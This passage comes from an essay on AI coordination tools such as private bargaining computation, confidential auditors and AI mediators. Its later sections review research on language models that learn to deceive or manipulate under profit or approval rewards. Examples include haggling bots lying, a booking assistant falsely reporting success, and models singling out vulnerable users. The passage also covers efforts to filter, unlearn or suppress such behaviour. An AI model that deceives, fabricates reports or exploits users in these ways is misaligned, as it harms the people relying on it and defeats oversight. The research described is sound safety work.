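Ruth and Omar don't need a clerk. *Privacy and data balkanization* (Huberman and Hogg, 2021) describes a method that relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. Suppose Ruth and Omar count in units of $10,000, so Omar's limit is 26. Ruth lists the prices she would accept, from 20 up to an agreed maximum of 28. They also agree on a prime number, here 47, and after each calculation they keep only the remainder from dividing by it. Omar picks 3 as his secret power and Ruth picks 5.

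1. Omar raises 26 to the power of 3 and sends Ruth the remainder, which is 45. She raises that to the power of 5 and gets 15.
2. Ruth raises every number on her list to the power of 5 and sends Omar the remainders. He raises each of them to the power of 3. Her own 26 becomes 11 and then 15.
3. They compare results. Both have a 15, so Omar's limit is on Ruth's list and a deal is possible.

Ruth should shuffle her list and pad it with dummy numbers, because the position of the match or the length of the list could otherwise reveal her limit. A real version would use a prime with hundreds of digits, so that neither person could work out the other's secret power.

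The answer to all three questions is "no" for this procedure, but its result still reveals some information. Suppose Omar thinks Ruth's limit is somewhere between $180,000 and $280,000. If the result is that no deal is possible, he learns that her limit is above $260,000. If they repeat the test with different figures, he can halve the range each time and find her limit to within $1,000 in seven rounds. They should therefore agree in advance how many tests to run. Gertner and Miller favour a single round because people who expect a second chance will begin with an unreasonable offer. They would allow another round if the parties have learned something new in the meantime.

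If the tool also gave a price, it would reveal more. If it recommends $230,000 as the midpoint, Ruth can double it, subtract her own $200,000 and get Omar's limit. In Gertner and Miller's escrow, this does little harm because by then the case has settled.

Private computation also doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. Ruth could falsely enter $240,000, and if the tool reported that a deal was possible, she would know to hold out for at least that much. The impossibility theorem for bargaining therefore applies to private computation as well as to any mediator.

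Cryptography can stop a seller from choosing a price after hearing what the buyer will pay. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023), the seller writes a price in binary and sends the buyer a coded version of each digit. The seller can later decode each digit in only one way, so the price can't change. The buyer then says what the item is worth to her. If the price is no higher than that, the seller reveals it and they trade. If it is higher, the seller proves this without revealing anything else about the price.

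A mediator could use the same idea to bind itself to a rule before hearing from its clients. But the rule can still be unfair, and clients who can't read it have to trust that it's fair.

### A confidential auditor

Suppose that a year after the sale, Omar suspects Ruth of secretly owning part of a new bakery nearby. Her bank records could settle the matter, but she doesn't want him reading them. Forethought proposes a confidential AI auditor for such situations. It would work roughly as follows:

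1. Ruth and Omar agree on an auditor and on its questions, for example whether Ruth has received income from any bakery within five miles since the sale.
2. Ruth gives the auditor her records, and it asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. The auditor answers the questions. It also reports how complete its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to distort its conclusions.
4. Ruth and Omar receive the same report, and the operator deletes her records from the auditor's servers.

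An auditor like this needs much less insight into people than a mediator does. It has to recognise forged documents and guess where someone might hide money, which takes some theory of mind, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone. Since Ruth and Omar choose the questions, it has little chance to steer them by choosing what to discuss.

They have to choose the questions carefully, though. If Omar asks about "bakeries", Ruth could answer truthfully without revealing that she owns a café that sells bread. And if he may ask as many questions as he likes, he can reconstruct much of what Ruth wanted to keep private, because twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities.

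A clean report doesn't prove that Ruth kept her promise either. Suppose one in five sellers in her position cheats, and the auditor catches 70% of the cheats without accusing anyone falsely. After a clean report, the chance that Ruth is cheating falls from 20% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8), or about 7%. This may be good enough for a bakery but not for a weapons treaty. Forethought thinks the most useful versions may need to be very reliable, and one project it suggests is a system that tries to detect whether the environment it is inspecting is fake.

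Ruth also has to trust the operator to delete her records. Forethought hopes that hardware could eventually prove which program is running and that the program can't keep or leak the data. Until then, whether the auditor is harmless depends on its operator. Deletion also makes mistakes harder to correct, so Ruth might want to leave a sealed copy of the records with a lawyer in case either party disputes the report.

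Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests AI arms inspectors that countries could trust not to leak their secrets. This would allow agreements that currently fail because a country can't prove it is complying without revealing too much about its military.

### What Forethought wants to build

The auditor is the last of six tools in Forethought's sketches of defence-favoured coordination technology, which start with those that seem most achievable today:

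- *Fast facilitation*: an AI interviews between 3 and 300 people, works out where they agree and revises its proposals until enough of them are satisfied.
- *Automated negotiation*: each party has an AI delegate, and the delegates bargain through a neutral mediator.
- *Arbitration*: an AI examines a contract and the evidence, makes a decision, and can release money that the parties deposited in advance. Either side can pay to appeal, in the end to a human.
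- *Background networking*: software infers what people want from their messages, searches and chatbot histories, and introduces people who could help each other.
- *Structured transparency*: an AI compares a public institution's internal records with its public statements and reports any inconsistencies without publishing the records.
- *Confidential monitoring*: an AI auditor checks whether someone is keeping an agreement.

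The two tools that need the least insight into individuals come last, so they are probably the hardest to build. They may also be the hardest to fund. Forethought expects companies to pay for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking, but thinks these two may need money from governments or philanthropists because their benefits are spread so widely. Without that money, the market will therefore tend to produce the tools that model people before these two.

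Negotiating delegates do worst on the three questions, and people may not always need them. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* argues that agents acting for individuals are only a small part of the range of possible designs, and often not an especially appealing part.

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help AI companies collude against the rest of society or help a small group plan a coup. It also warns that they could make people more selfish if automated enforcement replaces the social ties that now reward decent behaviour. *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that commitment tools could start a race to make credible threats, or lock in decisions before people are wise enough to make them.

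Forethought still expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm. Society might need the tools in order to agree on a careful pace for AI development, and somebody will probably build them anyway, perhaps with less thought for the risks. Building them also shouldn't do much to speed up more powerful AI, since Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes negotiation tools as peripheral to core AI progress.

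Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation, although a facilitator models people and chooses its words for their effect. The three questions concern what a tool could do to its users, while most of Forethought's worries concern what the users could do to everyone else, so a tool can raise one concern without the other.

### The AI layer as a lever of control

Critics of the sketches worry about who will control the tools. One reader told Forethought that power will concentrate wherever people settle trade-offs and lock in agreements, and compared controlling that point to owning the infrastructure of the financial system. If one model represents both sides, arbitrates their disputes and monitors the results, anyone who tampers with it can influence every step, and so could the model itself if it had harmful goals.

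Even a very small bias could move a lot of money. Suppose a single model decides a million disputes a year between landlords and tenants, worth $2,000 each, and wrongly favours the landlord in 1% of them. That would move $20 million a year from tenants to landlords, and no tenant could detect the bias from a single case. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, everything built on it will have the same blind spots.

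One possible check is to give the same cases to older and simpler models, which are less likely to be capable of sophisticated scheming, and investigate any disagreements. This works only if the models don't share the bias, so it would help if a different company had built them. Tools near the top of the table are easier to check. For example, anyone who has the five neighbours' figures can recalculate the median, no matter who wrote the software.

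### Capabilities that may favour cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues look at underlying capabilities rather than whole tools, and ask whether some help cooperation more than coercion. One of their candidates is skill at *cheap talk*, communication that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. They reason that people can ignore a channel if listening to it does them more harm than good.

That protects only people who can tell whether listening has harmed them, and participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment struggled to tell without feedback. Ignoring bad advice also protects only the listener, and in the prosecutor example the people harmed were the innocent defendants.

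Dafoe and colleagues also suggest trusted mediators, because honest people gain more than liars from being able to show that a message is true. But people can trust a mediator that doesn't deserve it, as the officers trusted their AI adviser in Forethought's coup scenario.

Trusted hardware that verifies observations seems a stronger candidate. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could show what happened in an accident, and they would be of little use to someone who wants to lie about it. But the hardware can confirm only what reached the sensors, and a capable planner could stage a scene for a camera, much as the models in Slater and colleagues' study staged scenes for simulated characters. Hardware that also enforces commitments is more dangerous, because it can make threats believable unless it accepts only multilateral commitments.

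Reputation systems are on the list too, because they give people something to lose if they cheat. But Dafoe and colleagues also note that reputation systems on the dark web help criminals cooperate.

### Tools that deceive nobody can still do harm

For years, a Zurich consultancy called AC-Treuhand helped chemical companies fix prices and share out customers by doing much of what coordination tools are supposed to do. The Court of Justice of the European Union found in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) that it organised meetings, collected and shared sales data, offered to moderate when the companies fell out, and encouraged them to compromise. The European Commission noted in *Antitrust* (2015) that it also monitored whether they kept their agreements.

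AC-Treuhand argued that it had only provided services and didn't sell chemicals itself. The court rejected this and upheld two fines of €174,000. The lesson for a mediator's designers is that honesty and neutrality between the parties are no defence when the agreement harms others.

A confidential auditor could make such cartels more stable. Suppose two bakeries agree to raise their prices, increasing each one's profit from $10,000 to $15,000 a month. A bakery that secretly undercuts the other earns $20,000 a month until the other finds out and both return to the old prices. If that takes a year, the cheater gains an extra $60,000. If an auditor who checks both bakeries' sales truthfully reports the cheating after one month, the cheater gains only $5,000 and then loses $5,000 every month compared with keeping the agreement.

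Colluding through a confidential tool would also leave less evidence. According to European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015), the chemical cartels came to light because one member blew the whistle. A company using such a tool might know much less about the other companies, and the operator might already have deleted the records. Companies using AI pricing software may not even need an agreement, since Dafoe and colleagues cite research arguing that the software could raise the risk of collusion without explicit communication.

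Assurance contracts could solve a coup plotter's main problem. In the earlier example with five commanders, each one stays out unless enough others seem likely to join. With an assurance contract, each could secretly pledge to join if at least two others do, and a tool would reveal the names only once three had signed. A commander who would welcome a successful coup could then sign without fear of acting alone. The plotter would no longer have to feign support, because the tool shows whether it exists. Officers who want to resist a coup could use the same tool to pledge to refuse together, so much depends on which group gets it first.

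Surveillance is another danger. An employer could ask an auditor whether any worker has contacted a union, and a one-word answer would be enough to do harm. Forethought's networking tool needs sensitive information about what people want. Forethought says that if too many people can see this information, companies and governments can exploit it, but if nobody can see it, criminals can use the tool to find each other.

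One partial answer is to keep the data secret but make the questions public. Competition law generally prevents rivals from sharing private information about their costs and prices, even when sharing would help the public, for example by increasing vaccine production during a pandemic. Huberman and Hogg suggest letting companies use private comparisons to find out whether sharing more would be worthwhile. A regulator could approve the exact question in advance without seeing anyone's data, allowing vaccine makers to check whether their production methods complement each other but not whether they would all like to raise prices. This would restrain only companies that use approved tools.

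### What these tools can't find out

A tool that compares two limits assumes that people already know what they are bargaining over. Suppose Omar would pay only $190,000 for Ruth's half of the bakery, but $220,000 if she promised not to compete. Ruth still wants at least $200,000. A private computation that compares only prices would correctly report that their limits don't overlap, but a mediator who had asked Omar what worried him could have found a deal.

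Gertner and Miller recognise this limit in their escrow and suggest offering a menu of agreements. The parties would rank the versions and make a secret offer for each, and the agent would choose the highest-ranked version on which their offers cross. But someone has to think of the versions. Ten optional terms produce 1,024 combinations, but none will include a promise not to compete unless somebody already suspects that Omar is afraid of a rival. The other simple tools have the same weakness. Neighbours can use a median rule to decide how much to spend on street lighting, but the rule won't reveal that they are worried about burglars and would prefer better locks.

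These tools can, however, reduce how much a mediator needs to know. Ruth and Omar could tell the mediator their fears and let it suggest terms, then use private computation for the price, so that it never learns their limits. If it falsely told Ruth that Omar would not go above $205,000, she could propose a test at $230,000, and the result would expose the lie as long as Omar took part honestly. The mediator would still know about her house payment and could use it to pressure her.

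## Whether the harmful use can be removed from a model

A mediator that knows about Ruth's house payment would be safer if it didn't know how to use it against her. Developers could try to remove the ability to manipulate people, or leave it in place and restrain its use through training, instructions or monitoring. Mediators built either way might treat Ruth equally well, but a tester can tell them apart by training them further on examples of manipulation. The ability was still there if the behaviour comes back after a few dozen examples, and it was removed if relearning takes nearly as much training as learning it the first time.

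Removal is only worth having if the mediator can still mediate afterwards, which depends on how closely the two uses are connected.

### Training one use and measuring the other

The clearest evidence about training comes from bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle over goods such as rice and soap. They rewarded it only for its share of the available gain. Another AI model rated its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Training it as a buyer lowered its honesty score by 0.35 points, and training it as a seller lowered the score by up to 0.72, although deception wasn't part of the reward. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. Honesty also fell when the trained models haggled over more expensive goods.

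Rewards for persuasion can have similar effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models had to persuade a listener using a fixed set of evidence, so fabricated evidence was easy to spot. Rewarding only the outcome made the models fabricate more. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model rewarded for the surplus it extracted went from naive haggling to sophisticated persuasion.

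All these rewards reinforce a model for getting its own way, whereas a mediator could be rewarded for the parties' joint gain. The results therefore show how easily a selfish goal brings out deception, but not what training in honest mediation would do. Models can also be willing to mislead people without being good at it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five untrained models that knew the other side's limit. The models' honesty scores were just above 1, the score for misleading but technically true statements, yet the side that didn't know the limit got the better deal.

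Social deduction games, in which players have secret roles, reward both reading people and misleading them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on each skill. One model's accuracy at identifying players' teams in the game Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. In a different game, the same kind of model learned to direct votes away from a hidden werewolf and towards a scapegoat. But each skill had its own reward, so this doesn't show that learning to read people made the model a better liar. A model trained only as Avalon's Assassin, who can win by identifying one particular opponent, improved while saying less and less, so it apparently learned to read people without learning to persuade them.

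Some evidence suggests that training models in competitive persuasion can also make them better at cooperating. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) trained models to persuade in social deduction games and found that they also did better in scenarios that required negotiation and cooperation. Understanding deceivers can also help their potential victims. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on records of reasoning about what Avalon players believed and wanted others to believe. It became better at detecting deceivers than GPT-5.6 Sol and two other leading models, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. It is still an open question whether a model trained this way also becomes better at deceiving.

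A small amount of bad training data may undermine a model's honesty. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which making 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. A company that trains an AI mediator on its most highly rated sessions could therefore make it less honest if the mediator manipulated someone in a few of them.

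No published experiment appears to have trained a model only on honest mediation and then measured whether it had become a better deceiver.

### Belief-tracking and deception inside a model

Even if both uses improve together, they might rely on different parts of a model. Sahin and colleagues looked for the parts that track false beliefs by testing *attention heads*, the components that move information between places in a text. They copied the output of one head at a time from one story into another and checked whether the model's answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of heads signalled that a character's belief was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer.

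Largely the same first group of heads also responded to outdated photographs and to variables in computer code that kept an old value. Adjusting these heads with a signal measured on photographs shifted the model's answers about beliefs as much as a signal measured on beliefs did. Disabling the heads to stop a model from planting false beliefs would therefore probably damage its handling of outdated information in general. However, the signals transferred less well to code, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

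*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that changing 0.001% of a model's parameters could significantly alter its theory of mind. But those parameters also affect how the model tracks word positions, so changing them doesn't remove a social skill in isolation.

Deception does seem to use what a model knows about the other person. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), two models each played a trading program that had received inside information, and were asked whether they had received any. When the manager reading the answer didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 in the other. These differences fell to 8 points and 1 point when the question was worded negatively. An honest mediator needs the same information about who knows what, for example to avoid revealing Ruth's deadline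 to Omar.

The two behaviours may still be separable even if they use the same information. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to process prompts about another person more like prompts about themselves. In the main test, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains an expensive object, and pointing to the wrong room counts as deception. A separate test checked whether the models could still say where someone else believed an object was.

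| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Correct on the belief test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

This is the most direct evidence that training can suppress deception while leaving belief-tracking almost intact. But the belief test was easy, and Mistral still deceived almost every time in a treasure-hunt version of the scenario. The training also taught models to tell a burglar where the valuables are. A mediator trained this way might tell Ruth that Omar can pay $260,000. The models could only choose a room, so the test didn't distinguish honesty from an inability to keep a secret.

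Harmful tendencies may also be partly separate from each other. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened three internal features of Llama 3.3 70B associated with manipulation and disregard for rules. The model's average score for antisocial choices rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5, partly because it became more willing to exploit people. Its self-reported ability to understand emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50, and its answers on deception didn't change.

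The main deception test may have been insensitive, because even prompting the model to be Machiavellian didn't change the test's results. Two questionnaire items, about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect, are better evidence, though two items are very few. The prompt must have changed the scores on both, since the average over all twelve items reached 4.83, but strengthening the features didn't change them.

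Other methods act when a model is choosing whether to deceive. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that a model's internal states can be used to predict that it will deceive, and that changing those states makes it more honest. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence where a model's reasoning commits to deception, for example when an investment adviser settles on the product with the higher commission. It then describes a way to adjust the attention heads involved. Such methods could restrain a mediator without making it worse at understanding people, but it would still have the ability to deceive.

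### Filtering training data and unlearning

Developers can try to keep an ability out of a model by *filtering*, which means removing the relevant text before training. They can also use *unlearning*, which means training a finished model to lose the ability.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In their largest models, hiding tokens was far more effective. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match a token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one. The token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable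 loss in biology or other subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of their models' training data, then tried to teach the models that knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards applied after the main training typically failed within a few hundred steps. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that later training usually puts a thin "wrapper" around an ability without removing it.

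How durable removal looks depends on the test. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge from the start. In its largest model, filtering alone lasted only 0.10 million tokens of retraining before the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. With suppression added, catching up took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many but still a tiny amount compared with the original training.

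### Why manipulation may be harder to remove than technical knowledge

Manipulation depends less than medicine does on specialised facts and more on a general understanding of people. Its basic lessons are that people with a deadline accept worse terms, that guilt makes it harder to refuse, and that people believe those they trust. These lessons appear in novels, news reports, advice columns and history books. An honest mediator needs them too, because without them it might not realise that Ruth's deadline weakens her position, or notice if Omar was using it to pressure her.

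O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has been less successful against harmful tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as producing toxic text. Manipulation probably falls in between, since confidence tricks use specific techniques but many forms of pressure don't. *Position* (2026) points out that simple filters can remove specific facts, while removing abstract concepts or viewpoints takes more sophisticated filters, which are becoming easier to build. Developers could use these filters to remove scam scripts and guides to psychological pressure, but they would have to remove far more to make a model ignorant of how pressure works.

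A user can also put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Supplying that information may take a research paper in biology, but one sentence could be enough for manipulation, such as an instruction to mention the house payment whenever Ruth hesitates. In Shkolnikov's experiments, giving models a reason to conceal the inside tip had much less effect than also telling them how to do it. The added instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other.

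These are reasons to expect filtering to work poorly against manipulation, but nobody seems to have tested this by training a large model on text without manipulation and measuring what it could still do.

### Suppressing particular tactics

Developers can stop a mediator from inventing deadlines or lying about Omar's limit without removing its social understanding. These are specific habits that a trainer with the mediator's records can check for and penalise. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) takes this approach, using training over whole conversations to reduce deception. Even a simple truth constraint more than halved GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories. Shkolnikov's result is also somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that a model with a motive to deceive doesn't always come up with an effective tactic by itself.

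Suppressing tactics could be enough for a mediator that only its developer can modify. But a goal that rewarded one tactic will usually reward its substitutes too. If a mediator earns more when Ruth accepts a low price, it still has a reason to mislead her with true statements even if it can no longer lie to her. Suppression should work better if the developer also removes the reward for misleading people.

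### Open weights

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can then run it privately and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Any safeguard therefore has to hold up against people trying to undo it.

For biological weapons, getting good training data may be a serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to create one fairly harmless set of data and tests on dangerous subjects. They also found that none of their safeguards withstood retraining combined with putting the relevant text in the prompt.

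Retraining may restore manipulation without such data. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' model became less honest by haggling with another model for profit. A company could accidentally make an open mediator less honest if it retrained it to increase commissions and checked only whether sales went up. Developers who release an open mediator therefore can't rely on restraint alone. People who use one need to know who last trained it and for what purpose. A company that hosts its own model can keep monitoring it and withdraw it, but its clients have to trust the company.

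### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether learning to mediate makes a model better at deceiving, researchers could train matched copies of one model with and without practice at reading people. Three groups would receive the same amount of training:

- The *inference group* mediates disputes and has to find out what each party believes and wants.
- The *informed group* mediates the same disputes but starts with a correct list of the parties' beliefs and wants.
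- The *control group* summarises conversations of the same length, with nothing to settle.

Both groups of mediators would earn rewards for the parties' joint gain. The researchers would discard every session in which a mediator misled someone, so that neither group practised deception. They would also have to check that the inference group had become better than the informed group at discovering what people think, because otherwise the comparison would show nothing about that skill.

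Every model would then try to deceive people whose beliefs it had to work out. It would have instructions to deceive in the tests of capability, and only something to gain from deceiving in the tests of propensity. The tests should include paltering and should measure each kind of influence separately. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) does this for persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. In one of its four settings, attempts at deception had a clear effect while attempts at persuasion had almost none, a difference that a single score for "influence" could hide.

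Suppose the control group succeeds at deceiving 40% of the time when told to, the informed group 45% and the inference group 60%. Practice at reading people would then account for 15 percentage points of the increase, and the rest of the mediation training for 5. If all three groups succeeded equally often, mediation training would not have made this model a better deceiver.

The researchers would need many copies because training results vary. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model four times to steer votes, its success rate rose by 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points. With that much variation, each group would need more than twenty separately trained copies for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error. This is feasible for small models. Carauleanu and colleagues trained three models five times each in about 65 minutes on a single processor, although training through conversation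 would take longer.

In a second stage, the researchers would suppress deception in the inference group and measure how much worse it became at mediating. They would then retrain it to deceive and count how many examples that took. If suppressing deception also made the group worse at mediating, the two abilities probably share a mechanism. If the group still mediated well and needed many examples to relearn deception, the researchers would have removed the harmful use and kept the helpful one. They would have to repeat the whole experiment with models of several sizes, because a larger model might have room to keep an ability that a small one loses.

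## Training and testing a mediator that must not deceive or manipulate

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to work with models that can deceive people, and train those models not to. To do that, they need a ban precise enough that a person or a program can check whether a model has broken it.

### What the ban should cover

Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if three conditions hold:

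1. The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
2. The listener believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The speaker doesn't believe the claim.

The definition describes beliefs and intentions in terms of behaviour, so it can apply to a machine. A speaker believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would act differently if it saw that the claim was false. It intends to bring about a decision if it would have been content to be honest had that decision been guaranteed whatever it said.

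The mediator's lie to Ruth about Omar's $205,000 ceiling meets all three conditions. If Ruth were certain to accept $205,000 anyway, the mediator would not need to lie. She acts as though the ceiling were real and would ask for more if she learned it wasn't. The mediator doesn't plan as though the ceiling were real.

But suppose the mediator's operator has given it a valuation that makes the bakery look nearly worthless. The mediator relies on that valuation in everything it does and tells Ruth that $205,000 is a generous price. She loses as much as before, but the mediator believes what it says, so by this definition it hasn't deceived her. Shkolnikov makes the general point that a model can cause harmful false beliefs without any internal mechanism for deceiving.

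Taken literally, the definition also covers an honest mediator. Omar doesn't know that Ruth is in a hurry, and he would offer less if he did. The mediator knows this, keeps her secret and persuades him to pay $230,000. All three conditions hold because the first requires only that the mediator intentionally caused his decision, not his mistake. A developer who penalised every such case would train the mediator to reveal secrets.

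Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition might include:

- *Incentive*: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them.
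- *Harm*: the person would have been better off without the influence.

A definition that required all four would miss open pressure. Suppose the mediator tells Ruth that it will bring up her house payment whenever she hesitates, because this makes people settle. She knows what it is doing, but it still wears her down. Carroll and colleagues would class influence that someone notices but hasn't agreed to as coercion, yet the mediator hasn't threatened Ruth, and she can still walk out. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires. Requiring all four would also miss a mediator that secretly played on Ruth's fears to get her a good deal.

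At the other extreme, some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that many useful systems, such as software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, exist to influence people. A mediator also exists to influence people.

It is also hard to know what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models tend to respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests a way around this problem. The paper calls deception *strategic* if it depends on rewards or instructions, so that the system tells the truth when rewarded for doing so. A tester can check for this without determining what the model believes. If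 the mediator reports Omar's ceiling correctly when it earns a flat fee, but reports a lower one when it earns a commission from Omar, that is evidence of strategic deception.

A workable ban therefore has to be a list of things that someone can check: whether the mediator said anything that contradicts what it had been told, whether Ruth drew a false conclusion from its true statements, and whether its approach would still have worked if she had known about it. Each check can give a training signal, though none of them defines deception or manipulation.

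### How rewarding approval favours vague agreements

The obvious reward for a mediator is the parties' approval. Suppose a mediator is learning to draft non-compete promises for many pairs of owners like Ruth and Omar. It can write vaguely that the seller "will not set up in competition", or specifically that the seller will not own or work in a bakery within two miles for two years. Under the vague wording, Ruth thinks she may open a café that sells bread, and Omar thinks she may not.

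The trainer asks people whether they approve, then shows each side how the other reads the wording, and asks again.

| Wording | Approve at first | Approve after learning how the other side reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 60% |
| Vague | 75% | 40% |

If the trainer rewards the first answer, the mediator will learn to write vaguely, even without being told or intending to mislead people, because training reinforces whatever wins approval. If the trainer rewards the second answer, which we can call *informed approval*, the mediator will learn to write plainly.

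Getting the second answer takes longer, so a company may want to collect it in only some cases. If it collects the second answer in a share w of cases and uses the first answer in the rest, the vague wording scores an average of 75 − 35w. This is below 60 only when w is more than 3/7, so the company would have to collect informed approval in at least 43% of cases, or give those cases extra weight.

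The trainer can find out how each side reads a clause by asking both to apply it to a few examples, such as the café. Someone other than the mediator should choose the examples, because the mediator could otherwise learn to choose ones on which both sides happen to agree.

Requiring informed approval can prevent a settlement, because some disputes end only when both sides can accept a vague sentence. The case they would disagree about may never arise. If Ruth has no interest in running a café, forcing her and Omar to settle the question could make the sale fall through.

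It also can't expose a lie about Omar's limit, because the mediator has promised not to reveal that limit to Ruth. In simulated disputes, the trainer sets both parties' limits, so they can check every statement about them.

### What happens when models learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a trip, and users gave bad ratings when told about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that the booking had succeeded or trying to talk them out of the trip.

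In another setting, users asked for advice about temptations such as drugs. Most rated the model highly for good advice, but some did so for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else properly. A mediator trained this way might serve most clients well but mistreat the few who would still rate it highly.

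The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning, which it hadn't done in training, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answers, but it suggests that training could give a mediator sincere-looking reasons for thinking that $205,000 is best for Ruth, such as sparing her a stressful dispute. The mediator might then fall outside the formal definition of deception, as the one with the false valuation did.

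Competition can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models compete to sell a product, promote a political candidate or write a popular post about a news story. A simulated audience of twenty characters chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows the percentage of messages that another AI model flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

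| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained to predict the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

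El and Zou emphasise a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The rates stayed low, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. But all the other rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The gains also appeared in tests with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the originals in 520 of 925 comparisons.

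The last two columns help show whether learning to read people makes a model more deceptive. Models that had also learned to predict the audience's thoughts made more false claims in three rows, fewer in two and the same number in one. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and the audience wasn't human, but it fits the idea that deception depends more on what a model is rewarded for than on how well it reads people.

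Both studies used small models, but later work is consistent with their findings. In the 2026 haggling experiment, for instance, models rewarded only for profit became less honest.

### Better examples and a better reward

Developers can try to filter harmful behaviour out of the training data. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove conversations in which their model had behaved harmfully. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which the second model was less likely to notice. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It also improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the remaining harm.

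For a mediator, filtering out sessions in which someone is misled also removes useful experience, because those sessions will often be the hardest disputes, with angry parties and a lot at stake. A mediator that never trains on them may be honest but bad at mediating.

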